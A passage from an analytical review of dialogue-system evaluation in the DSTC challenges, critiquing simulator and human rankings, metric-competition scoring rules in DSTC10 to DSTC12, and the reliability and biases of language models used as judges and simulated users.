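The simulator and human rankings agreed slightly better than at DSTC8, with a correlation of 0.79, and the simulator's top two teams also ranked highest with people. Teams 6 and 7 were the exceptions to this agreement. In simulation, Team 7 scored 33 points lower than Team 3, but people had slightly more success with Team 7.

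Li, Zhu and colleagues think that false details partly explain this, because Teams 7 and 6 both lost about 20 points in the database check. They admit that the size of the gap remains unclear. The check explains very little of it, because the two teams still ranked third and fourth in the human evaluation after the check, and the simulator applied its own database check.

Human scores can also be wrong. In the table, workers believed they had succeeded between 9 and 27 percentage points more often than they had. Team 7 would have won the track on the workers' judgement alone. An automatic check against the database improved the human evaluation because it tested something the workers couldn't see.

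### Human ratings throughout the contest

DSTC9's interactive track had people rate submissions throughout the contest as a different remedy. Mehri and colleagues showed these ratings beside the automatic scores on the leaderboard for the static half. Developers in the interactive half also received visitors' comments as they came in.

For each interactive system submitted along the way, the organisers aimed for 100 conversations with three raters each. They don't report what they paid the raters, but at about $15 an hour, the rate DSTC11 later paid, 300 readings would cost roughly $225 if each took three minutes. Advertising adds about $84 per system. Testing nine systems once would therefore cost around $2,800, which is affordable for a funded track but too much for a team that wants to test a new version every day.

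The static ratings cost less, with 90 per submission, but were much noisier. Under the earlier assumptions, a submission's average rating has a standard error of 0.10 to 0.15 points. Suppose a team submits five equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score would be about 1.16 standard errors too high, giving the team an apparent improvement of 0.12 to 0.17 points from luck alone. The final gap between first and twentieth place was about the same size.

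Human scores can therefore mislead a team that chases small gains, just as automatic scores can. No comparable group of teams worked without continuous rating, so its effect on the quality of the DSTC9 entries is unknown. Teams still optimised for metrics. WeChat, for example, used METEOR and BERTScore to choose its entries. This didn't harm the ranking, because it was based only on human ratings, which covered all 33 static submissions.

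### What a filter saves

Human raters can't always score every entry. Gunasekara and colleagues report that DSTC9's track on answering tourists' questions from web pages received 105 entries from 24 teams, and only 12 went on to human evaluation. One team's best entry found the right piece of information less than 1 per cent of the time, so it could be rejected without human raters.

A filter also makes the remaining comparisons more precise. ConvAI2 paid for about 600 conversations with its six finalists. Spreading them over all 23 entries would have left about 26 for each. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the gap between two systems would have doubled from 0.14 to 0.28. Lost in Conversation's lead of 0.43 would then have been only one and a half standard errors, too small to be sure of. The filter nearly removed the best system, but it also let the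 organisers collect enough conversations per finalist to identify it. Dinan and colleagues say it would have been very difficult to choose finalists without automatic metrics.

Filters are safer when the automatic score checks something with a right answer. In the track with 105 entries, systems had to detect that a question needed outside information, find that information, and then write a reply. *Beyond Domain APIs* (2021) reports that the human ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the scores for finding the information, 0.77 with those for detecting the question, and 0.65 with the reply's BLEU score.

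These figures are encouraging, but they cover only the 12 finalists, so they can't show whether any of the 12 teams that the filter removed had a good system. The human scores also included a penalty for errors in detecting questions, so part of the agreement on that step was built in. The paper calls 0.86 significantly stronger than the other two correlations, which is doubtful with so few systems.

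### Making the filter safer

Organisers can test their metrics on a few absurd systems, as Dinan and colleagues did with the fixed reply. If one of these systems would qualify, the metric shouldn't decide which teams advance. Organisers need to run this test before they announce the rules, because removing a metric halfway through the competition is unfair to teams that relied on it.

The choice of finalists also depends on how the scores are combined. ConvAI2's best-rank rule kept systems that were good on only one metric, but it also let through any that exploited a flaw in a single metric. The 105-entry track averaged 1/rank over all its metrics, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With two metrics, an entry that ranks first and tenth scores (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, which beats the 0.5 of an entry that ranks second on both.

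The task-oriented tracks had a better safeguard. DSTC8 had people evaluate every entry with more than 50 per cent success in simulation, plus each team's best entry even if it scored lower, unless it had a serious fault. This reduced 38 entries to 25. Team 11 got through only because of the best-entry rule and finished ahead of three teams that had passed the threshold. DSTC9 also kept each team's best entry and reduced 34 entries to 21. In that track, Team 9 had less than 50 per cent success with the simulator but 55 per cent with people.

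But one entry per team wouldn't have been enough. According to the leaderboards on ConvLab's *DSTC8 Track 1* page, the winner of the human evaluation was its team's submission 4, but the same team's submission 1 had scored higher with the simulator. Four of the 11 teams had a different best entry on the two tests. If organisers can have people test only one entry per team, they could let the team choose it, since its members have talked to their own systems. In *AuGPT* (2021), which describes a DSTC9 entry, the team had experts pursue randomly chosen goals with its final system and record every mistake, which can reveal faults that a success rate doesn't show.

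A large drop in the scores isn't a safe place to cut either. In both years, the simulator scores fell sharply after the fifth-placed team, by 21 points at DSTC8 and 16 at DSTC9. Cutting there would have done no harm at DSTC8, where the same five teams also led the human evaluation, but at DSTC9 it would have removed the teams that people ranked third and fourth.

Organisers could also have people score a few rejected entries, chosen at random, to get some idea of how often the filter goes wrong. If one in five of the rejected entries deserved a place in the final, a sample of five would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time.

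For open-domain chat, the best filter may be a short round of human evaluation. ConvAI2 could have given each of its 23 entries 10 conversations and still had 370 left, or about 60 for each of six finalists. Ten conversations are too few to pick a winner, but they would probably have kept Lost in Conversation in the contest. Assuming the same standard deviation of 1 point, a system that people rate at 3.1 on average would score below one they rate at 2.3 only about 4 per cent of the time, and it would have to score below at least six others to miss the final.

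## Challenges in which the metrics themselves compete

ConvAI2's organisers used automatic metrics to pick finalists, and only afterwards learned how badly those metrics matched people's opinions. In three later editions of DSTC, teams submitted metrics as their entries. They tuned the metrics on conversations that people had already rated, and the organisers ranked each metric by its average correlation with hidden human ratings of new conversations.

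Such a track doesn't need many chatbots, because every reply or conversation is a data point. DSTC10 had thousands of data points, while DSTC9's interactive ranking had 11. But ranking metrics this way favors those that score single replies or conversations accurately. A metric like FlowScore, which at DSTC9 was good at ranking chatbots but poor at scoring single conversations, would have done badly.

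| | DSTC10 | DSTC11 | DSTC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What metrics scored | Replies | Replies and whole conversations | Whole conversations |
| Hidden test data | Five English datasets | 4,839 replies and 277 conversations in three languages; 2,105 replies and 59 conversations in reworded English | 120 English conversations |
| Scores required | One per reply | One per quality | One per quality |
| Official result | Average of 11 correlations | Average over qualities, then over languages | Average of ten correlations, ignoring minus signs |
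| Teams | 9 | 7 | 2 |

DSTC10 and DSTC12 also had safety subtasks. No teams entered the one in DSTC10. Two teams entered the one in DSTC12, where they beat the baseline at detecting unsafe replies in several languages but did no better than chance on culture-specific harms.

### DSTC10: five hidden datasets

The DSTC10 organisers gathered 14 public datasets for development, with 37 rated qualities in total, and kept five others for the final test. Teams could use any existing data or model, but could not train a metric directly on human quality ratings. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* explains that metrics trained this way easily overfit, picking up peculiarities of the training data that don't carry over to new conversations.

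Nine teams submitted 35 sets of scores, and only each team's best set counted. The last column below shows the result recalculated with equal weight for each hidden dataset.

| Team | Development data | Hidden data, official | Hidden data, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.389 | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| 8 | 0.394 | 0.282 | 0.261 |
| 1 | 0.337 | 0.278 | 0.306 |
| 9 | 0.314 | 0.269 | 0.285 |
| 6 | 0.392 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
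| 3 | 0.260 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| Baseline (Deep AM-FM) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.103 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.023 | 0.027 |

The official average covers 11 correlations, eight of which come from two datasets with ratings for four qualities each. The other three datasets have ratings for one quality each. If each dataset counted equally, Team 1 would have won. Its metric combined DynaEval with USL-H and DEB, and it did far better than Team 5's on a set of replies written only by people. The official weighting is defensible because the two larger datasets also have the most ratings, but the order of the leading teams depends on the choice of weighting.

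Team 5 came from the Chinese company Meituan. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe its metric in *MME-CRS*. It computes seven scores in five groups, which cover fluency, relevance, engagement, specificity and how naturally one topic follows another. To combine them, the team took 300 samples from each development dataset and computed each score's correlation with the human ratings of a given quality. Negative correlations became zero, and the rest determined the weights:

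weight = correlationᵈ / Σ correlationᵈ

With d = 2, scores that correlate at 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 get weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The team then averaged the weights over all development datasets with ratings for that quality.

The winning entry's result depended on how its seven scores were weighted. Zhang and colleagues report 0.310 for the entry, slightly more than the official figure, but 0.276 with equal weights. In their results, the fifth-placed team had 0.279.

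According to the organisers, the top three teams' results show the advantage of combining several metrics, but the winner's own tests suggest that checking in two ways whether a reply follows from the conversation helped most. The winner's average fell to 0.111 without the relevance and topic scores, and barely changed without the specificity scores. The scores from Teams 5, 6 and 8 were also closely correlated with one another, so their good results are only partly independent.

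Team 5's lead was small. It entered five versions, and by its own figures only two beat the runner-up's best entry, one by 0.0003. It trained its engagement score on 13,124 replies with human engagement ratings from the first ConvAI competition. That seems to break the rule as the organisers state it, although Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as covering only the 14 development datasets. Without the engagement score, the team's average would have been 0.3005, still just above the runner-up's 0.2993.

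### One score for four qualities

Entrants in DSTC10 submitted a single score per reply, which was correlated with human ratings of each quality. On the larger of the two main datasets, the winner's correlation was 0.55 for relevance and 0.22 for grammar. On the other, it was 0.45 for relevance and 0.09 for grammar, below the baseline's 0.17.

No metric could have done well on everything under this rule. Suppose a metric somehow reproduced the average of people's own ratings for four qualities, and any two of these qualities correlate at r. Its correlation with each quality would be

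√((1 + 3r)/4)

which is 0.50 if the qualities are unrelated and 0.79 if r is 0.5. An average of 0.296 is still far below either figure, but the maximum wasn't 1 even with perfectly reliable ratings.

Part of the task was also easy because the replies in the two main datasets ranged from random lines and early neural network output to replies by GPT-3 and by people.

### Team 7's collapse

Team 7 had the best results on 11 of the 14 development datasets and an average of 0.522, well ahead of everyone else, but its average on the hidden data was 0.023. The organisers call this surprising but do not explain it, and they do not describe Team 7's method.

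Team 7's correlation was less than two standard errors from zero on each of the five hidden datasets, which is about what a team would get by submitting its scores in the wrong order. A simple mistake in preparing the file would explain the collapse at least as well as overfitting, the more obvious cause. An overfitted metric usually keeps some ability, and even the untuned baseline reached 0.184.

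The smaller falls, of between 0.09 and 0.12 for Teams 5, 6 and 8, are better evidence of tuning. Every team did worse on the hidden data than on the development data, but the organisers' own baseline improved from 0.137 to 0.184. The organisers conclude that the hidden datasets were challenging, but if the data had simply been harder, the baseline should have fallen too. More likely, teams had chosen scores and weights that suited the 14 development datasets, and they lost part of that advantage on new data.

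### DSTC11: three languages

At DSTC11, one task required a metric to work in English, Chinese and Spanish. Teams gave each reply separate scores for appropriateness, richness of content, grammar and relevance, and scored whole conversations for coherence, likeability, informativeness and overall quality. The organisers let teams train on part of the rated development data, which DSTC10 had forbidden.

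| | English | Chinese | Spanish | Official average | Without Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replies** | | | | | |
| Team 4 | 0.482 | 0.394 | 0.589 | 0.488 | 0.438 |
| Team 7 | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.564 | 0.366 | 0.266 |
| Team 5 | 0.370 | 0.070 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.220 |
| Baseline | 0.294 | 0.075 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.185 |
| Team 2 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| **Conversations** | | | | | |
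| Team 4 | 0.534 | 0.713 | 0.808 | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| Baseline | 0.241 | 0.465 | 0.808 | 0.505 | 0.353 |
| Team 5 | 0.187 | 0.136 | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.161 |

(The team numbers are new and don't match those of DSTC10.)

Team 4 won clearly. Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) describe its method in *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*. They asked ChatGPT to rate a reply or conversation from 1 to 5 on a named quality and to return only the score. When it rated every reply in a conversation separately, they took the average, and when it carried on the conversation instead, they asked again until they got a number.

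They combined these ratings with four other scores. One came from a model that detects scrambled sentences, and another from a model that tells the real next reply from a random one. The third measured how probable the words of the reply were, and the fourth came from a model trained on signs of engagement on Reddit. They adapted the DSTC10 winner's method to set the weights. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they kept scores with a reliably negative correlation, because a score that consistently falls as the ratings rise still contains information about them.

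Machine translation supplied the Chinese and Spanish training data, but more of it wasn't always better. The team used only the best 5 per cent of the translations to train the model that detects scrambled sentences, but 75 per cent for the model that recognises the next reply. The difference makes sense because a clumsy translation of a good sentence can look like a scrambled sentence but still be on the right subject.

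The winning entry combined simple prompting with trained models, although the paper's title mentions only prompting. The team submitted four versions, including one that used ChatGPT alone. The official table lists only each team's best result, so it doesn't show how much the trained models added.

### Three Spanish conversations

The official average gives each language a third of the weight. The test data had 99 whole conversations in English, 175 in Chinese and three in Spanish.

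With three items, a Spearman correlation can only be 0, ±0.5, ±0.87 or ±1. The baseline and Team 4 both score 0.808 in Spanish, which is the average of 1, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.5, one value for each quality. A random ranking without ties would reach at least 0.5 half the time. Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues acknowledge that the Spanish results are not statistically significant, but they still count them in full.

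Leaving Spanish out lowers both averages and increases Team 4's lead over the baseline from 0.18 to 0.27, because both had the same high score on the three conversations.

For single replies, Spanish had 388 items, enough to give a usable correlation. The organisers note that Team 4 did best in Spanish and worst in Chinese, and they call for metrics that perform as well in Chinese. But most of the Spanish replies came from the DSTC10 datasets, which cover a wide range of quality, while most of the Chinese ones came from three Chinese chatbots. The gap could therefore come from the replies rather than the language. To separate the two, organisers would need to test the same rated replies in every language.

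### Rewording the conversations

DSTC11's second task tested whether metrics still work on reworded text. The organisers paraphrased English conversations, or translated them into another language and back, and kept the original human ratings. On individual replies, Team 4 again scored highest, with 0.489 to the baseline's 0.339. On whole conversations, the baseline scored highest with 0.480, followed by Team 4 with 0.303, and the other two teams scored lower.

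The organisers call the baseline far superior here, but the difference could well be due to chance unless the two metrics made very similar errors. With 59 conversations, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.13 on Fisher's scale, and the gap between them is 0.21.

The scoring also doesn't quite measure robustness. The organisers wanted metrics that agree with people equally well before and after rewording, but they ranked them only on the reworded text. A mediocre metric that rewording doesn't affect would rank below a good one whose agreement with people drops sharply. Comparing the results with those of the multilingual task doesn't help, because its 99 English conversations include 40 that the rewording task did not use. A direct test would score the same 59 conversations in both versions and report the change.

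### Telling chatbots apart

The entry that came second on reworded replies shows that a high correlation can be misleading. Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues (2023) built its three metrics in two weeks and describe them in *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat*.

1. They gave open language models a fixed prompt with two examples. The average correlation was 0.081, mainly because the models often failed to return a score. The team then entered a 3, and for grammar it submitted random numbers.
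2. They trained a small network on the internal representations that the models computed while answering. This solved the formatting problem but reached only 0.174.
3. They used ChatGPT and, for each new reply, searched the development data for similar replies. These went into the prompt with their human scores. The average was 0.419.

The third metric had a correlation of 0.488 with human ratings of appropriateness over the whole test set. When Plátek and colleagues separated the replies by source, the correlation was 0.383 for the chatbot BlenderBot 3, 0.122 for ChatGPT and 0.091 for GPT-3. The metric separated the sources much better than it separated good and bad replies from the same chatbot. One small source from the DSTC10 data was an exception, with a correlation of 0.803.

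The human ratings made the sources easier to separate. Two of the older datasets used scores from 0 to 1, while the others used 1 to 5. Plátek and colleagues report that the organisers had not put them on a common scale. Nearly every reply from those two datasets therefore ranked below nearly every other reply, regardless of quality.

The effect can be large even if only a few replies are involved. Suppose a share p of the replies comes from the low-scale datasets, and a metric recognises these but knows nothing else. If all the low-scale ratings lie below the others, and no two ratings are equal, its Spearman correlation would be

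√(3p(1 − p))

For p = 0.1, that is 0.52. The formula describes an extreme case, and the problem affects only appropriateness, the one quality those two datasets have. Organisers could avoid it by computing the correlation within each dataset before averaging, as DSTC10 did.

### DSTC12: small models and ten qualities

DSTC12 restricted teams to open language models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers, Mendonça and colleagues, wanted efficient methods that didn't simply prompt the strongest commercial models. The track's results therefore provide little evidence of how well larger models can evaluate dialogue.

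Eleven teams registered, but only three took part in the track and only two in the metric task. Each team could submit up to five times and saw its test result immediately, though the ranking stayed hidden until the end. The organisers' baseline, a single prompt to Llama-3-8B, beat both teams. Team 2 also used one prompted model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
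| Empathy | 0.065 | −0.079 | −0.118 |
| Trust | −0.112 | 0.007 | 0.241 |
| Skill | −0.096 | −0.225 | −0.109 |
| Talent | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Capability | 0.068 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Relevance | 0.234 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Non-repetition | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| Proactivity | −0.025 | −0.146 | 0.019 |
| Curiosity | 0.225 | 0.369 | 0.006 |
| Overall | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| **Official average, without signs** | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
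| **Average with signs** | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The official score drops the minus signs before averaging, so a metric that gives high skill scores to the chatbots that students found unskilled earns as much credit as one that agrees with the students. The two teams swap places if the signs are kept.

Mendonça and colleagues justify the rule by saying that some teams may have scored a quality in reverse because definitions were inconsistent. This doesn't explain the figures for skill, which are negative for all three entries. Under the baseline's prompt, a higher score means the chatbot showed more competence, so the baseline's scale wasn't reversed. More likely, the models scored skill by different criteria than the students did, or the true correlation is near zero.

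Ignoring signs also rewards noise. With 120 conversations, the correlation between random scores and human ratings has a standard error of about 0.09. On average, its size without the sign would be

0.09 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.07

so random numbers would get an official score of about 0.07, more than two-fifths of the winning 0.168. With the signs kept, they would average zero. The organisers say most of the correlations were statistically significant, but with 120 conversations a correlation has to reach about 0.18, and only 10 of the 30 do. All three entries pass that threshold for overall quality.

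### Why the development results didn't last

*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes four methods that Team 1 tested. The first prompted small language models, with a different combination of prompt, model and conversation extract for each quality. Two others trained small models on human ratings, one to predict a number (regression) and the other to choose a category (classification). The fourth, a hybrid, used prompting for five qualities and regression for the other five, based mostly on which had done better on the validation set, development data that the team held back from training.

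| Method | Validation, without signs | Test, without signs | Test, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Regression | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Classification | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The official score can be misleading because it ignores whether correlations are positive or negative. Team 1's classification method scored nearly as well as the other methods, even though its positive and negative correlations almost cancel out. Its −0.28 for relevance even counts as the best relevance result among Team 1's methods and the baseline. Ignoring the signs didn't suit Elizabeth and colleagues, who tuned their methods for positive correlations. If the organisers had kept the signs and taken each team's best entry, Team 1's regression would have scored about 0.126 and the baseline 0.122, effectively a tie.

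The hybrid fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that correlations may have been lower on the test set because all the automatic metrics favoured the chatbot Mistral relative to the others, while students ranked it significantly lower. With six chatbots in the test set, this disagreement could reduce the correlation substantially. In the most extreme case, where a metric ranked all 20 Mistral conversations at the top and students ranked them at the bottom, a correlation of 0.5 among the other 100 conversations would become slightly negative across all 120.

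Elizabeth and colleagues point to the rating scales, an explanation I find more convincing for their trained models. The scale for relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity ran from 0 to 100 in the development data, though most ratings were between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the test data. The development set combined two collections from different years with different chatbots. If students had rated one collection out of 10 and some of the other out of 100, a trained model could do well just by recognising which collection a conversation came from, which is the same problem as in DSTC11.

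The results fit this explanation. On the validation set, correlations for these four qualities were between 0.65 and 0.79 for the trained models and between −0.02 and 0.19 for prompting. On the test set, where the shortcut did not help, the trained models' correlations were between −0.28 and 0.20.

The team also had little training data, because only 54 of the 185 development conversations had ratings for all ten qualities. The researchers added conversations from the FED study and DSTC9, whose ratings covered different qualities. They treated topic depth as talent and recovery from errors as skill, and they acknowledge that this matching was entirely subjective.

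### Reading the scores across editions

The winning scores for replies were 0.296 at DSTC10 and 0.488 at DSTC11, and the winning score for conversations at DSTC12 was 0.168. The challenges differed too much for these scores to show whether metrics improved or got worse. DSTC10 correlated one score with several qualities, DSTC11 pooled replies from very different sources, and DSTC12 tested conversations with recent chatbots, which are harder to tell apart. DSTC12 also limited the size of the models and had only one rater per conversation, compared with four per reply in DSTC10's main datasets.

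Deep AM-FM was the baseline for the first two editions, but it does not offer a common standard. Its official average for replies was 0.184 both times only by coincidence, since the DSTC11 version used different language models and its average combines 0.294 in English with much lower scores in Chinese and Spanish. Within DSTC11, its scores ranged from 0.075 for Chinese replies to 0.480 for reworded English conversations, even excluding the three Spanish conversations. The choice of test data can evidently change a metric's score by more than the gap between a baseline and a winner.

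To measure progress, organisers would have to run old winners on new data. DSTC11's winner relied on ChatGPT, so it could not have entered DSTC12, but the organisers could have run it outside the competition. Researchers can also test new metrics on old data. *LLM-Eval* (2023), for example, tested prompted versions of Claude and ChatGPT on the two main DSTC10 datasets. Such tests become less reliable once the ratings are public, because a newer language model's training data may include them.

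As of June 2026, no later edition had run a metric track. The DSTC website listed DSTC12 as the latest completed edition and gave no details of a thirteenth.

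## Language models as stand-ins for human raters

DSTC12 limited model size, so its low correlations are weak evidence about the strongest judges. Researchers outside the series have tested larger models as judges, which fill in the questionnaire, and as simulated users, which replace the person in the conversation. A track could replace people in either role or both.

### Judges and participants

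The most encouraging results with participants' own ratings come from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 Mechanical Turk workers got help with a maths problem or a document from one of nine language models. Each worker then rated the assistant from 1 to 10, and GPT-4o read and rated the same conversations. The researchers sorted each task's conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's and the workers' group averages was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents.

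Each of those averages covers about 16 conversations, so much of the disagreement between individual raters cancels out. When two workers used the same assistant for the same problem or topic, their ratings differed by more than one point in 56 per cent of tutoring pairs and 42 per cent of document pairs. These figures can't serve as a human benchmark for the judge, because the workers had separate conversations and some of the difference in ratings reflects real differences between those conversations.

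Correlation with human scores is much lower for single conversations in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026). Four open models with up to 30 billion parameters judged the success of 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had each filled in a survey afterwards. The best model's correlation with the participants' scores was 0.32. Participants gave middling scores to 92 per cent of the conversations, which makes a high correlation hard to achieve. When one of the 91 most successful conversations was paired with one of the 35 least successful, the best judge identified the more successful one 94 per cent of the time. On 1,000 more ordinary pairs, no judge was right more than 66.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for always choosing the longer conversation.

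More capable models seem to agree better with human ratings. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) compares five models with people's reports on their own interactions with a robot. Correlations for satisfaction ranged from 0.18 to 0.65, and the stronger models generally had higher correlations.

But even a strong model can be badly miscalibrated. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out customer-service tasks with an AI agent and filled in a survey. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did (more than half the length of the scale) and their willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded.

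Zhou and colleagues also give each model an agreement score, which is 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the scale. GPT-5.1 scored 72.1, and groups of people scored 97.4 against one another. The human score is probably based on group averages, because individuals who did the same task in separate conversations would have had to give nearly identical ratings to score that high. If so, the gap between the two scores exaggerates GPT-5.1's disadvantage.

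### Judges and readers

Most studies compare language-model judges with people who only read the conversation. *T1-Bench* (2026) and *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) test assistants that complete tasks, and *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests AI interviewers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support.

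| Study | Material | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T1-Bench*, coherence | 60 conversations | 0.46 (Spearman) | 0.69 (alpha) |
| *T1-Bench*, helpfulness | 60 conversations | 0.53 (Spearman) | 0.66 (alpha) |
| *InterviewPlayground*, rapport | 100 excerpts | 0.67 (alpha) | 0.68 (alpha) |
| Kumar and colleagues, median of 21 qualities | 200 conversations | 0.60 (kappa) | 0.58 (kappa) |
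| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents*, which system is more satisfying | 175 pairs | 59% same choice | 47% same choice |

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro for the interviews, Gemini 2.5 Pro for the support conversations, and Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini for the pairs.

In every row but the last, the comparison favours the judge, because the researchers compared it with the average or median of several people. The earlier formula for one rater and the mean of two others becomes, for k others,

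r × √(k/(1 + (k − 1)r))

With three experts and an r of 0.58, that is 0.68, so Gemini's 0.60 is somewhat worse than a fourth expert would manage. The same calculation gives 0.77 for rapport. For coherence in *T1-Bench* it gives at least 0.75, far above the judge's 0.46, even though the paper recommends the judge as a proxy for people. (Kappa and alpha aren't correlations, so these figures are approximate.)

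*Persona-Guided LLM Agents* compares the judges with individual annotators, which is fairer. The judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This is possible because a judge can capture the opinion people share with less noise than an individual annotator adds. The result probably understates how good the judges were, since annotators called 22 per cent of the pairs a tie and the judges almost never did.

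High correlations can also come from a mix of systems that are easy to tell apart. In *MultiTalk* (2026), Gemma-4-31B's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.84 or higher on every group of measures, but this figure pools 100 samples from five speech models. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that its judge ranked systems by naturalness with 100 per cent accuracy, counting only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly.

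### Factual and felt qualities

DSTC12's baseline did far better on non-repetition than on trust. This may be because a judge can check the transcript for repetition, while a user's trust in the chatbot depends partly on the user.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern among readers. Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (a kappa of 0.77) or explored the other person's experience (0.76), but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of that person's feelings (0.29). Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the qualities where the experts agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of agreement figures across the 21 qualities. The equivalent correlation for crowd workers was only 0.17.

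In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each reply. The language model judge matched their most common rating 63 per cent of the time when all five agreed, and 34 per cent when only two did. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between judges' and people's ratings of single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

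How well a language model agrees with human raters may depend more on the visible signs of a quality than on whether the quality is factual or felt. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged rapport nearly as consistently as trained readers did, even though rapport sounds like a feeling. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the model judge agreed with people better on naturalness (0.70) than on coherence (0.51), which requires following the logic of a whole conversation.

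However, if a language model's ratings agree with readers' ratings of how a conversation felt to a participant, that only shows that the model's ratings match the readers' guesses. Kumar and colleagues' experts rated how understood a reply would make someone feel, but nobody asked the person who had shared the problem. Some people also trust chatbots more than other people do, whatever the chatbot says. Neither readers nor a better model could predict that part of a participant's rating.

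### Measuring the judges' biases

A rule that ignores content offers an easy test for a preference for long conversations. Züfle and colleagues' rule of choosing the longer conversation worked fairly well for chats between strangers. They also collected 200 voice calls in which people booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. For these calls, choosing the shorter one correctly identified which agent handled the task better 65.0 per cent of the time. No judge was more accurate than that, although human raters agreed with one another 84.2 per cent of the time. A fixed correction for length would therefore help in one setting and harm in the other. The judges were the same open models as before, so stronger ones might do better.

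A judge with position bias favours whichever of two conversations comes first. Züfle and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and found that two of their models chose the first conversation about 90 per cent of the time. Researchers often combine the results from both orders, which removes the bias but can leave little information. A judge that picks the first conversation 90 per cent of the time can choose the same conversation in both orders for at most 20 per cent of pairs. Scoring conversations one at a time avoids the problem, and in this study it was about as accurate as the best pairwise judging.

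Judges may also give high scores to a style that people don't like. For example, GPT-5.1's scores for human-likeness were high, but the participants often found the same agent robotic. Inflated scores change the ranking only if the judge overrates some systems more than others. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a study of emotional support chatbots, human and judge rankings of six models correlated at 0.545, and the main discrepancy was one DeepSeek-based model that the judges ranked higher than people did.

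The usual suspicion is that judges favour their own relatives. A test for this has to allow for general leniency and for the possibility that the judge's own model really is better:

self-preference = (judge − human score for its own model) − (average of judge − human scores for the others)

A judge's self-preference is how much more it overrates its own model than others, so a judge that overrates its own model by 0.9 points and the others by 0.5 has a self-preference of 0.4. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) made this kind of comparison and found that GPT-4o overrated itself no more than it overrated other models. Dou and colleagues found no self-preference in five judges either. GPT-4o gave its own tutoring the highest score, but three other judges and the human participants also rated GPT-4o's tutoring highest. As a simpler precaution, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) bars the models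 under test from judging.

Checking results with a second judge is less reliable. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), which tests speech models, had Sonnet-5 repeat all the judging and found the same ranking of models every time. This rules out a bias specific to one judge, but not one that judges share, such as the preference for Mistral at DSTC12.

### Simulated users

The older user simulators at DSTC8 and DSTC9 followed a programmed list of goals. A language-model simulator receives a description of the user and the task, reads the conversation so far, and writes the user's next message. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), this makes conversations more varied but introduces new faults, such as wordiness and slipping out of the user's role.

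Dou and colleagues tried to reduce these faults by using profiles of real users. They had GPT-4o describe each user's knowledge, preferences and habits, such as message length or reactions to suggestions. Another copy of GPT-4o then played that user in a conversation with the same assistant, and a judge rated the result. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the real users' ratings.

| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
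|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, profile of interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The researchers emphasise the figures for the 27 groups and conclude that simulators are a practical alternative to human evaluation. The evidence is good for ranking tutors, and even the simulator without a profile ranked the nine tutors in nearly the same order as people did.

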